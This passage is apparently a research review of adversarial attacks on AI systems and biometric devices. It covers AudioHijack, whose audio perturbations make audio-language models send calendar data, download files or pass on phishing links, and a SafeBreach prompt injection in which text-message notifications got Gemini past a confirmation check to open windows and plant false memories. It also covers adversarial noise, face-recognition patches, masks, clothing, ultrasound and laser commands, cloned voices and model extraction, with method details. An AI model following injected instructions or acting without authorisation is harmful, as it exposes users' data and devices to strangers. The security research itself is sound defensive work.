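Such a model can also combine actions. If it lists the user's appointments and then emails them, the message contains information that the attacker didn't have. However, the model responds to everything in the conversation, including the developer's instructions and the user's request, and an attacker who tampers with a recording doesn't know what the user will ask about it.

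Altered sound can also reach these models in a file, without being played aloud near a device, because people give them meeting recordings, podcasts and video clips to summarise. The attacker can be a stranger with no access to the user's device.

### AudioHijack

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, a method for an attacker who can alter a recording and knows the model's structure and parameters, but neither sees nor controls what the user says or types. The alteration makes the model begin its answer with words the attacker has chosen, without hiding a spoken command in the recording. For example, the model begins by agreeing to list the calendar and email it to someone, then continues from its own words as if the user had made the request.

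The optimisation minimises three terms together:

L_target + α L_echo + β L_attention

L_target measures how unlikely the chosen answer is, averaged over a set of user requests so that the attack doesn't depend on any one of them. For most models, the attacker can compute the gradient of L_target directly. But four of the 13 models tested convert some or all of the sound into tokens by replacing each short stretch with the nearest entry in a fixed list. A tiny change in the sound usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the gradient is zero. AudioHijack therefore computes the gradient as if the model used a weighted mixture of entries, with larger weights for nearer ones. In a simplified version, entries at distances of 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0 get weights of 51%, 42% and 7%. A tiny change in the sound shifts these weights slightly, so the attacker can use the gradient to adjust the sound.

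L_attention deals with the user's request. For every word it generates, a language model assigns weights, called attention, to everything that came before. When attacks failed on new requests, the model had given most of its attention to the request and little to the altered recording. If W is the average attention that the chosen answer gives to the recording, the third term is

L_attention = max(κ − W, 0)

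The attention term penalises the attack until W reaches a minimum κ. On one model, clips optimised for a single request worked with new requests only 18% to 65% of the time, depending on the attack's aim. Clips optimised over many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time, and the attention term added 1 to 14 percentage points.

AudioHijack divides the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and, rather than adding noise, convolves each piece with its own short filter, which starts out as the impulse response of a real room. The optimisation then adjusts the filters. To keep the change from sounding suspicious, L_echo penalises any difference between the altered recording and the original with ordinary room echo. The result resembles the same speech or music recorded in a more reverberant room.

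Across the 13 models, the average success rate was 84% to 94% for each of five aims: making the model say that it can't hear, refuse a request, give false information, pass on a phishing link or adopt a persona. Three of the models could also use tools:

| Unauthorised action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| File download | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
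| List the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The ranges cover two ways of phrasing the chosen answer. The paper's headline range of 79% to 96% comes from this table. The lower figure is the three-model average for emailing the calendar, and the higher is the average for the more successful form of web search. The email attack succeeded least often on Voxtral-Mini because the model often asked the user for confirmation before sending anything. For the other aims, success rates were lowest on SpeechGPT, which has only 1,000 sound tokens, at 15% to 42%.

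The tests of the first five aims used 130 altered clips, each tried with 100 requests, for a total of 13,000 trials. They provide strong evidence that a clip works with unfamiliar requests, but weaker evidence that any recording can carry an attack. When Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of a one-minute recording, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on the smallest model. The rate fell to 58% when they altered 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording, and rose to 89% when they altered 30 seconds of it.

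The signal-to-noise ratio, 10 log₁₀(P_signal / P_change), was about 29 decibels, which means the sound had about 800 times the power of the change. However, Chen and colleagues measured the change against a copy of the recording to which they had already added echo, so the ratio leaves out the echo, which may be the most noticeable difference from the original. They also ran no listening test. A user without the original to compare might well accept the echo as natural, which would fit what Travers and colleagues found about plausibility, but this remains to be shown for these clips.

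Chen and colleagues then sent clips to three commercial voice agents through their programming interfaces, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral:

| Aim | Azure, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral-Mini | Mistral, Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that it can't hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse a request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Give false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
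| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Use a tool without authorisation | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are lower and vary more than those on local models. They also overstate how often a newly made clip would succeed, because Chen and colleagues used only clips that had already worked locally. For the first two agents, the attackers had an open version of nearly the same model. Voxtral-Small has the same audio encoder as the model they used to make the clips but a different language model, and it used a tool without authorisation in 41% of trials. The attack transferred much better here than between the copies of DeepSpeech, although the shared encoder made the test easier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between unrelated families of models remains weak.

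None of these trials used a phone, a smart speaker or a loudspeaker. The researchers also defined the tools themselves, so the agents did not act on anyone's real calendar or email account. OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, nevertheless includes smart speakers among the systems that the attack can hijack. The word "inaudible" is also misleading, because the change is echo at ordinary audible frequencies. According to CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*, the researchers told both companies before publication, and Microsoft acknowledged the findings. The researchers also tried several countermeasures, most of which did little to stop the attack.

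### Adversarial noise played aloud

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) played their attack through the air. They computed short bursts of noise that made Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen", alone or followed by a request to delete calendar events or send money. When given to the model directly as audio files, bursts of two or four seconds worked every time in all 12 settings tested, even when their amplitude was limited to 1% of the maximum.

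For the physical trial they allowed 10% of the maximum, played the noise on a laptop, recorded it with an iPhone 15 and passed the recording to Qwen2-Audio. The iPhone served only as a microphone, and Siri played no part. The success rate depended on which distortions they had simulated while computing the noise:

| Distortions simulated | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Shifts in time | 0% |
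| Shifts in time and background noise | 0% |
| Shifts in time and missing frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Removing random frequency bands during the optimisation improved the success rate because it prevents the attack from relying on a few frequencies that the laptop's loudspeaker or the phone's microphone might reproduce badly. Each percentage comes from ten outputs that differ only in the model's random choices, and the paper gives neither the distance between the devices nor results from different rooms. The 100% result shows that the attack can work over the air, but not how often it would work in an ordinary home. Changing the sampling rate by a fifth stopped the recorded noise from working at all, while the original file still worked every time.

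The same researchers also played a different noise over 25 speech recordings. It made Qwen2-Audio's transcripts much less reliable than random noise of similar strength did. Telling the model to ignore background noise made little difference.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) gave more attention to distance and played instructions to multimodal agents over the user's own speech, with some tests at two to five metres. The instructions could still work at the distances tested, although the signal generally weakened, and inaudible sounds lost effectiveness faster than audible ones. Some of the sounds were commands in a foreign language that the user may not understand, which are not adversarial examples in the sense used here.

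The model in Sadasivan and colleagues' trial wrote "Hey Qwen, send money to X", but it had no tools, so it could not send money. The researchers acknowledge that they left out wake-word detection and password checks. On a smart speaker, the noise would also have to trigger the separate wake-word detector, unless the user had already woken the assistant.

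## Tests of phones, cameras and voice assistants on sale

A finished product contains parts that most laboratory trials leave out, such as a wake-word detector, a liveness check, a limit on attempts, and undisclosed image or sound processing. An attack has to get past all of them, including those the tester doesn't know about. The tester sees little beyond the result, such as whether a phone unlocks, and can only guess which part caused it.

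### A patch on a phone screen

*From Pixels to Reality* (March 2026) presented DiPA, a dodging attack on a commercial face recognition camera. A person registered with the camera holds a smartphone near their mouth with a computed pattern on the screen, and the camera fails to identify them. A screen avoids the colour errors of printing and lets the user change the pattern in seconds.

The researchers had no access to the camera's model, so they computed the patterns on three open-source matchers (ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace) and relied on transfer. For each user, they minimised

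Σ cos(fₖ(A(x, pool(p))), fₖ(x)), summed over the three matchers fₖ

Here x is the user's photograph, p is the pattern and A pastes the pattern onto the face. The matchers take images of only 112 by 112 pixels, and a pattern made at that resolution would look very coarse on a phone screen. The attack therefore adjusts a high-resolution pattern and shrinks it at every step by median pooling, which replaces each small block of pixels with its median.

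Five volunteers took part. For each method they had five personal patterns and tried each one five times, which makes 125 trials per method. The researchers showed three earlier attacks on the phone screen in the same way:

| Method | Camera failed to identify the user | Camera's mean confidence that a face was present |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling-Attack | 24% | 43.9 |
| FaceOff | 24% | 52.0 |
| AdvMask | 28% | 56.3 |
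| DiPA with a smoothness penalty | 56% | 61.6 |
| DiPA without it | 48% | 62.6 |

All five success rates are multiples of 4%, although 125 trials would allow any multiple of 0.8%. That would happen if the five trials of each pattern always gave the same result, or if the researchers counted patterns instead of trials. Either way, the sample is effectively 25 patterns per method, all from the same five people. By that count, DiPA's better version succeeded with 14 patterns and the best earlier method with 7. Two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about one time in twelve. The comparison also puts the earlier methods at a disadvantage, because they were designed for printed objects or image files.

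A phone held in front of the mouth might confuse the camera just by hiding part of the face, without any computed pattern. *From Pixels to Reality* states that the camera still recognised people who held up a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, but gives no figures.

Like other dodging attacks, DiPA doesn't unlock anything. It wouldn't help a burglar much, because a home camera set up to recognize the family already labels a burglar as a stranger. It matters more where cameras are used to find particular people. The researchers told the camera's manufacturer about the attack but didn't report a fix or name the model.

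### A textured mask on a phone

To unlock someone else's phone, an attacker has to impersonate its owner. In 2023, Yang, Liu and colleagues tried this with adversarial textured 3D meshes (AT3D), which are 3D-printed pieces that the attacker sticks over part of their face. Adjusting every point of a piece separately tends to produce a shape that fools only the surrogate model. AT3D instead adjusts a fairly short list of coefficients in a statistical model of human faces. These coefficients describe overall shape and skin texture, so every candidate still looks like part of a face.

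The targets included commercial services for face recognition and liveness detection, two phones and two automated access control systems. The researchers showed an attacker unlocking a phone while wearing one of the pieces. Much of the attacker's own face stays visible and moves naturally, which probably helps the attacker pass liveness detection.

AT3D comes closer than any of the laboratory trials to the threat people usually imagine, in which a stranger designs an object on a computer, wears it and unlocks someone's phone. But the result is three years old and comes from very few devices. It doesn't show whether later software on the same phones would stop the attack, or how often the attack would work on a phone that compares depth maps.

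### Clothing and home cameras

Several small companies sell clothes with patterns meant to hide the wearer from cameras. For Mozilla's undated *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a journalist set up an Imou home security camera to send an alert whenever it detected a person, then walked past it in ordinary clothes and in each product. The camera sent no alert for any of Yelo Pomelo's four items or any of AntiAI Clothing's garments. The garments did not work against a webcam program that detects people by the position of their bodies.

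The review doesn't report how many times the tester walked past in each garment or how often the camera missed people in ordinary clothes. Luck probably doesn't explain the result, since a camera that missed one ordinary walker in ten would miss four in a row only once in 10,000 times. A more serious concern is that many home cameras pause between alerts. If the walks were close together, that pause would look the same as successful evasion.

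Mozilla also tested glasses from Reflectacles, which block or reflect infrared light. The Imou camera still detected the wearer, but the tester's iPhone and a colleague's Windows computer stopped recognising their owners. Face ID looks for open eyes in infrared, and lenses that block infrared hide them, so these failures probably have nothing to do with adversarial patterns.

Sellers of adversarial clothing sometimes promise protection from face recognition, which is a different task from detecting a person. Cap_able, an Italian label whose most expensive garment costs $770, tests its designs on YOLO, a popular object detector. A jumper that hides its wearer from YOLO still leaves the face uncovered. NtechLab, which sells face recognition and so has an obvious interest in defending it, said in February 2023 that its system worked on people in such clothes, according to Biometric Update's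 *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*.

### noRecognition in simulation and on the street

Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City, has searched for such patterns on a much larger scale in a project called noRecognition. His software replaces the plain clothes in pictures of people with a generated pattern and records how detection models respond (Startland News, *No Recognition*, 2026). By August 2026 he had run 31.7 million of these digital tests, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026).

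The 11 target models include a person detector extracted from the software of a camera in use. This is apparently the detector that *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) traces to Flock Safety, whose cameras read number plates for American police departments. According to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell*, patterned clothing that covered the whole body hid the wearer from this detector in 148 of 240 simulated tests (61.7%), compared with 90% for YOLOv5, a freely available detector. Testing only on YOLOv5 would have greatly overstated how well the patterns work against the camera's software.

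Covering the body sometimes defeats a detector by itself, so Swearingen also tests a plain black garment of the same size and counts only the difference between the two results. hamradio.my doesn't give the black garment's result for the 240 tests, so some of the 61.7% may come from covering the body rather than from the pattern. A person walking past a camera also appears in many frames. If the detector had an independent 61.7% chance of missing them in each frame, it would miss them in ten frames in a row only 0.8% of the time. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the real chance is higher, but it is probably well below 61.7%.

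In the public test in August 2026, Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a working Flock camera. *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing, and that the wheels caused difficulties. A wrapped car is rigid, while a shirt folds and stretches as its wearer walks, so one successful drive is weak evidence that the patterns would work on clothing. In June, testing printed fabric with real cameras was still one of the project's goals. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) refers to "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

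Cluley reports Swearingen's claim that the system beats all of the detectors, which seems to mean that each detector has been beaten by at least one pattern. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he was still looking for one pattern that works on many models, which someone wearing a single shirt would need. He keeps the strongest patterns offline so that camera makers can't train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how well the patterns work. By 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for the clothes, according to rawveg.

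### Hidden commands against smart speakers

Adversarial audio has worked on commercial voice assistants at least once. In 2020, Yuxuan Chen, Xuejing Yuan and colleagues published Devil's Whisper, an attack that hides spoken commands in songs. Adversarial examples computed on one speech recogniser rarely transferred to another at the time, so the researchers combined two surrogate models: a small one trained on the target company's online speech service's responses to about 1,500 queries, and a large open-source recogniser unrelated to the target. They attacked Google Home, Amazon Echo, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana. At least one adversarial example worked for 98% of the commands, which is a generous measure because an attacker can make many versions of a command and needs only one to succeed.

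Three years later, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, tried this and other published attacks on five assistants. They used an Echo, a Google Home, an iPhone 13 with Siri, a Samsung S20 with Bixby and a Microsoft Surface Book with Cortana. They first sent the sounds as files to the online speech services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, then played them to the devices through a portable loudspeaker. The table gives successes out of ten:

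| Attack | Amazon, file | Google, file | Microsoft, file | Echo | Google Home | Cortana | Siri | Bixby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled speech | 9 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech reversed in tiny pieces | 8 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack computed on DeepSpeech | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SpecPatch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Devil's Whisper | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
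| SMACK | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The first two attacks distort a command until people struggle to understand it. SpecPatch adds a short burst of sound to what the user is saying. SMACK changes only the rhythm and pitch of normal speech.

Wang and colleagues made new examples with the Devil's Whisper attack, which worked every time as files on the Google and Microsoft services but never on a device. To check whether the music had drowned out the commands, they put clearly spoken commands into the same music at the same strength and played them in the same way. The assistants recognised them all. The researchers suspect that the devices' sound processing removes the perturbation. The attack may also have failed because they tuned it for loudspeakers less carefully than its inventors had.

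Ten failures in a row also don't rule out an attack that sometimes works. An attack that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten tries in about one test out of 18. If the true success rate were the same for all five assistants, their 50 failures together would make a rate above about 6% unlikely.

SMACK worked best over the air, but it can only make an assistant transcribe a sentence as a similar-sounding one. In one example, the assistant transcribed "typhoon" as "an iPhone". The speech is plainly audible, so someone in the room would probably notice it.

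Wang and colleagues also tested FakeBob, which attacks speaker recognition. It failed in all ten attempts on each of Google's assistant, Siri and Bixby. To work when played through the air, it needed noise about as loud as the speech. The researchers therefore played genuine recordings of the owner's wake word with white noise 5 decibels below the speech. Google's assistant woke 70% of the time, Siri 20% and Bixby never. At the attack's higher noise level, Siri and Bixby would rarely detect the wake word, even if the attack had fooled the check on who was speaking.

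These results are out of date, because Amazon has rebuilt Alexa around large language models and Microsoft has withdrawn Cortana. AudioHijack has since manipulated the newer kind of model, but through programming interfaces, not through a smart speaker in a home.

### Ultrasound and lasers

Two well-known attacks on voice assistants exploit the microphone and leave the speech recogniser alone. DolphinAttack, which Zhang, Yan and colleagues described in 2017, plays commands at frequencies people can't hear. The attacker takes an ordinary recording m(t) and uses it to vary the strength of a tone at a frequency f above 20,000 Hz:

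s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft)

A perfect microphone would pass this on unchanged, and the device would filter it out as ultrasound. Real microphones are slightly non-linear, so their output also contains a small multiple b of the square of the input:

b s(t)² = b (1 + m(t))² (1 + cos(4πft)) / 2

The device filters out the part that contains cos(4πft), because its frequency is about twice that of the original tone. What remains is

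b/2 + b m(t) + b m(t)²/2

The middle term is the spoken command, now at ordinary speech frequencies. The recogniser receives a slightly distorted recording of a person talking and transcribes it correctly, so training it on adversarial examples would not help.

Zhang and colleagues used ultrasound to activate Siri, Google Now, Cortana, Alexa and two other assistants, but only from less than two metres away. Ultrasound fades quickly in air, and playing it louder can make the loudspeaker produce audible sound.

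Light Commands, which Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues made public in 2019, works at much longer distances. The attacker points a laser at the microphone and varies its brightness in step with the recording. The tiny microphones in phones and speakers respond to the changing light much as they do to sound. The researchers controlled a smart speaker from as far as 110 metres away and showed that the beam also works through a window. The attacker needs to see the microphone opening and aim at it precisely, so the attack can't reach a phone in a pocket. A thick cover over the opening also helps, because it blocks light more than sound.

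A software update can't replace a microphone, but it can add a check for the traces these attacks leave, such as the distortion term b m(t)²/2, or make the assistant check who is speaking before it does anything important. Whether a device now on sale still responds to these attacks depends on both its microphone and its software, so neither of these older results shows whether current models do.

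### Printed photographs and fabric masks

The Which? tests described earlier are by far the largest set of product tests. A printed photograph fooled 133 of 208 phone models (64%). A success rate across models is more useful to a buyer than one from hundreds of attempts on a single phone.

A good face matcher doesn't prevent this, because a matcher that is better at recognising real faces is also better at recognising the owner in a photograph. According to *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026), earlier studies found that face recognition systems accepted over 90% of printed photos and replayed videos, with a few exceptions, one of which was a system that also often failed to recognise its genuine users.

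Some makers have made face unlock harder to fool with a photograph, as Google did with the camera-based unlock on its Pixel 8. Owners of the phones that Which? unlocked with a photograph can use a fingerprint or passcode instead.

Masks have usually required more money and skill than photographs. In one study reviewed in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks*, two commercial systems rejected silicone masks of eight people when set to accept only one stranger in 10,000. Nylon masks printed with a face are much easier to get, and the thin fabric stretches over the wearer's features, so the printed face takes on the shape of a real one. For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), researchers ordered masks from an Etsy seller and photographed them on people and mannequins to imitate attacks on smartphones. They were collecting images for testing liveness detection and did not count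 how many phones the masks unlocked.

*Kominiarki wracają. Mogą oszukać systemy biometryczne* (Benchmark.pl, September 2026) reported that researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology had found that fabric masks can mislead advanced biometric systems and are cheaper and easier to obtain than silicone ones. A fabric mask has depth, unlike a photograph, but it takes the shape of the attacker's face rather than the phone owner's. A phone that matches the owner's depth map should therefore be harder to fool with one than a phone that uses only colour pictures.

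A photograph costs almost nothing, so an attacker with a stolen phone would reasonably try one first. Criminals who target identity checks in apps often bypass the camera and feed the app fake video.

### Cloned voices

Voice cloning gives an attacker a cheap alternative to adversarial sound. Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues, in *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants*, published in June 2026, tested cloned voices on three smart speakers in a quiet living room, from within one metre. They enrolled an owner's voice on each device and played a clone of the owner saying only the wake word. They then gave the command in a different voice. Each result in the table comes from at least ten trials:

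| Cloning tool | Apple HomePod Mini | Amazon Echo Show 5 | Google Home Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble.AI | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| PlayHT | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| Coqui XTTS v2 | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| SV2TTS | rejected | accepted | rejected |

All three speakers checked the voice only during the wake word, so an attacker needs to clone just one or two words, and anyone can say the rest. The cloning tools learned from recordings of the owner that did not contain the wake word.

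The devices behaved very consistently. In a longer test with two XTTS clones, they misidentified the female clone in two of 50 trials and the male clone in one. But repeated trials with the same voice don't show how well the method works on other people's voices, and the main results don't come from a large group of owners.

Resemble.AI, the only tool that fooled all three devices, had to be trained on recordings of set phrases. An attacker would have to persuade the victim to read the phrases aloud or piece them together from other recordings. The other tools needed no set text, and 13 or 14 seconds of speech was enough for two of them.

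What an attacker can do with a successful voice clone also depends on the device. The HomePod needs the owner's iPhone nearby for many personal requests, so an attacker alone in the room gains little. The Echo could buy things on Amazon, and did so without any check when nobody had enrolled a voice. The order would still go to the owner's address. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues recommend that makers add detection of synthetic speech, and report no fix.

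Phones rejected cloned voices more often in the 2023 tests by Wang and colleagues. Clones of the owner's voice made from a short sample never woke Siri or Bixby, and at least half of the best clones also failed. Both studies played the clones through loudspeakers close to the device in good conditions, so neither shows whether they would work through a door or over the noise of a television.

### Instructions in a notification

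Google's assistant Gemini can read a user's new notifications aloud, and anyone who knows the user's phone number can trigger a notification by sending a text message. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), by the security company SafeBreach, describes how the company used this to control the assistant through prompt injection.

Google had already blocked an earlier version of the attack, in which the hidden text told Gemini to open a window as soon as the user said something like "thanks", and Gemini now refused every time. The researcher Or Yair found that Gemini would still open the window if it first asked the user and the user said yes. Google's check apparently compared Gemini's last question with the user's reply.

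The new attack made Gemini ask in Chinese whether to open the window, then ask a harmless question in English. A user who knew no Chinese would take the first question for a glitch and answer "yes" to the second. The check then treated that answer as permission to open the window. In another version, the first question appeared only as the text of a link, which the assistant shows on the screen but doesn't read out, so a driver wouldn't notice it.

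With these methods, Yair opened a connected window, started a video call on the victim's phone, saved a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and set up a daily task to read the user's messages. SafeBreach published videos showing that the attacks were possible, but it gave no success rate or number of attempts, so the attacks' reliability is unknown.

SafeBreach reported the flaw to Google on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved content classifier stopped the attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that Google made the change on its servers and that the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real users. Unlike adversarial audio, the attack needed no loudspeaker near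 the phone and no knowledge of the model's parameters.

### How quickly product tests go out of date

Google took 89 days to fix the flaw, and users did not have to install anything. SafeBreach published its account on 3 June 2026, more than six months after the fix, so the attack it described no longer worked by then. However, a company that replaces the model behind an assistant on its servers may bring back a weakness it had fixed, and an owner would have no way to notice.

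Publication adds further delay. The article on the cloned-voice tests appeared in 2026, but the HomePod Mini ran software version 16.6, which Apple released in 2023. Apple may have improved or loosened its voice check since then, and the version number lets readers see that the result may not apply to the HomePod now on sale. The DiPA camera is unnamed and no version is given, so nobody else can repeat that test or find out whether the manufacturer acted on it.

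Weaknesses in hardware last longer. A phone that a photograph could unlock in 2022 may well still be in use, with the same front camera. People also often keep smart speakers for many years, and the microphones stay the same. Old tests of these devices can still be informative if the maker hasn't added a check in software.

A successful attack proves that the tested version of a product was vulnerable, but a failed one, such as Devil's Whisper in 2023, shows only that the attack did not work as the testers built it. An attacker who buys the same speaker can adjust the sound for weeks and try again after every update.

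## Surveys and incident records

Tests of individual products can't show how many devices are exposed or whether criminals use adversarial examples, so researchers have searched apps for models that anyone can copy, questioned companies and reviewed reports of real attacks.

### Models inside shipped apps

An app that recognises faces without an internet connection has to contain the model, so everyone who installs the app gets a copy. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) studied how well developers protected these copies. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found models in 1,468 of them. Of these apps, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted. Only 26% of the Google Play apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the Chinese stores.

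To recognise an encrypted file, Sun and colleagues measured its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i. If all 256 possible values are equally common, H is 8. Encrypted files come very close to that, while ordinary models mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The cut-off was 7.99, and a separate check ruled out files that were merely compressed.

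Encryption often gave models little protection, because a phone has to decrypt a model before running it. Sun and colleagues ran 82 apps with encrypted models on their own phones and looked for the decrypted model in memory. They got the model to run in only 29 apps, partly because some of the others required a local phone number or bank account. They copied the model from 18 of the 29, which is 62%, not the 66% reported in the paper. Their choice of Chinese apps also favoured widely used models.

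Those 18 models exposed far more than 18 apps, because many developers buy from the same few suppliers. The same models and protection appeared in 347 of the 866 apps that used encryption. Many of the models in the study performed security functions. Liveness detection appeared in 872 apps and face recognition in 294. One liveness model was used in 81 apps, so anyone who learned to fool it in one app could try the same input on the other 80.

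These counts are six years old, and they cover apps that people install, not the face unlock built into a phone. Extraction has become more automated since. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that a tool called DeMistify ran 82.73% of the models it took from mobile apps. *Impressively Scary* (2025) accessed models inside Instagram and TikTok using a Pixel 4 with Android's restrictions removed.

In the newest count, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (November 2026), Agyemang, Asante and colleagues gathered 1,137 files and bundles of models that Apple builds into its operating systems. They took them from Apple's system software and two test devices, and many were copies of the same model on different products. Of the 1,137, 368 (32%) had their parameters stored in plain form. The largest groups of models handled speech, search and battery management, not face unlock.

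The collection also included the model that detects Siri's wake word. Agyemang and colleagues recovered its layer structure, but whether an attacker could read its parameters directly is less certain. Their test sampled values from each file and checked that they looked like ordinary decimal numbers. In 43 of the 281 files that passed, all the sampled values were identical, so passing is weak evidence that those files contain readable parameters. Thirteen of the 43 belonged to the wake-word model.

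Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports, about a crash and two leaks of internal names, and Apple replied that none of these issues crossed a security boundary. The researchers didn't report the readable parameters, so Apple's reply doesn't settle whether the company considers those a risk.

### What a copied model gives an attacker

An attacker who copies the model can mount a white-box attack instead of a black-box one. Phones of the same type running the same software generally use the same matcher, and only the enrolled embeddings differ. An attacker can therefore extract the model from their own phone, compute gradients on a computer and make as many attempts as they like. The victim's phone allows only a few failed attempts, but this limit doesn't restrict the search because the attacker presents only the finished result to that phone. The attacker can also run a photograph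 of the victim through the copied matcher to estimate the enrolled embedding.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full access.

Developers usually strip a shipped model of the parts needed to compute gradients, which is an obstacle for attackers. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in their review *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, describe tools that convert such a model back into one that can compute them. An attacker can also look for a similar model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) notes that developers commonly adapt public models because training from scratch is expensive. A method called Smart App Attack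 identifies the public model behind an app and uses it to build a surrogate. It succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps whose models had been adapted in this way (72%). Success here means that the app's model gave a wrong answer, which does not by itself give an attacker access to anyone's account.

Huang and colleagues argue that having the model isn't enough to exploit a system, because the attacker must also get the altered input into a device whose owner normally controls what goes in. This objection is good for an app that sorts the owner's holiday photos but much weaker for a lock screen or a doorbell camera, since a thief with a stolen phone chooses what to put in front of its camera. The thief must still pass liveness detection and make the perturbation work through a real lens.

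### What companies report

Surveys of companies are better evidence of how seriously they take the problem than of how often attacks happen. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Siva Kumar and colleagues in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. Even if the 28 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. The companies also came from 11 industries, so the study reveals little about phone makers.

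Raff and colleagues also cite studies from 2021 and 2022 to support their view that most practitioners are unfamiliar with adversarial machine learning. This limits what any survey of attacks can find, because people who don't know what an adversarial example is are unlikely to recognise or report one.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024) reports a later survey of 271 people who work with AI, recruited in 2023. It collected information on topics including who can access a company's data and models, to compare this with the access that attackers have in research papers. Such answers can show whether a white-box attack is plausible at a given company, but not whether anyone has tried one.

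Companies that do nothing may be making a reasonable choice. Robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs, and Raff and colleagues worked out when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose a normal model is right with probability A on ordinary inputs and falls for every attack, and attacks make up a share p of all inputs. A robust model loses z in accuracy but makes no more mistakes on attacks than on anything else. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, the robust model is better only if

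z < A p

If accuracy is 95% and one input in 100 is an attack, the company should accept an accuracy loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. Including the cost of training the robust model would lower that limit.

However, a successful attack on a lock or a bank account usually costs much more than an ordinary error. If it costs k times as much, the same reasoning gives

z < k p A / (1 − p + k p)

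If one input in 10,000 is an attack but each successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit is 0.94 percentage points, almost the same as before. The answer therefore depends heavily on p and k, which companies rarely know.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models, but they make an exception for models shipped to end users who could include a motivated attacker. Their example is Cylance, an antivirus product also sold to home users. Researchers reverse-engineered its list of trusted software and added text from that list to malicious files, which the product then classified as harmless. Phones and home cameras also fit this exception, because an attacker can buy one and take it apart.

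### Do real attackers compute gradients?

At a seminar on machine-learning security in 2022, people from industry repeatedly told academics that real attackers guess. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or a gradient computation.

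Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a security company for data from a working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small group of the rest and found decades-old tricks.

This evidence is incomplete because the sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, which may exclude well-made adversarial examples. The Carlini–Wagner attack, for instance, can push an input well past the decision boundary, so that the model assigns high confidence to the wrong class. The detector would classify a phishing page altered in this way as safe, and no expert would look at it.

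Researchers usually measure the effort behind a black-box attack by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's working time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none of them included human labour.

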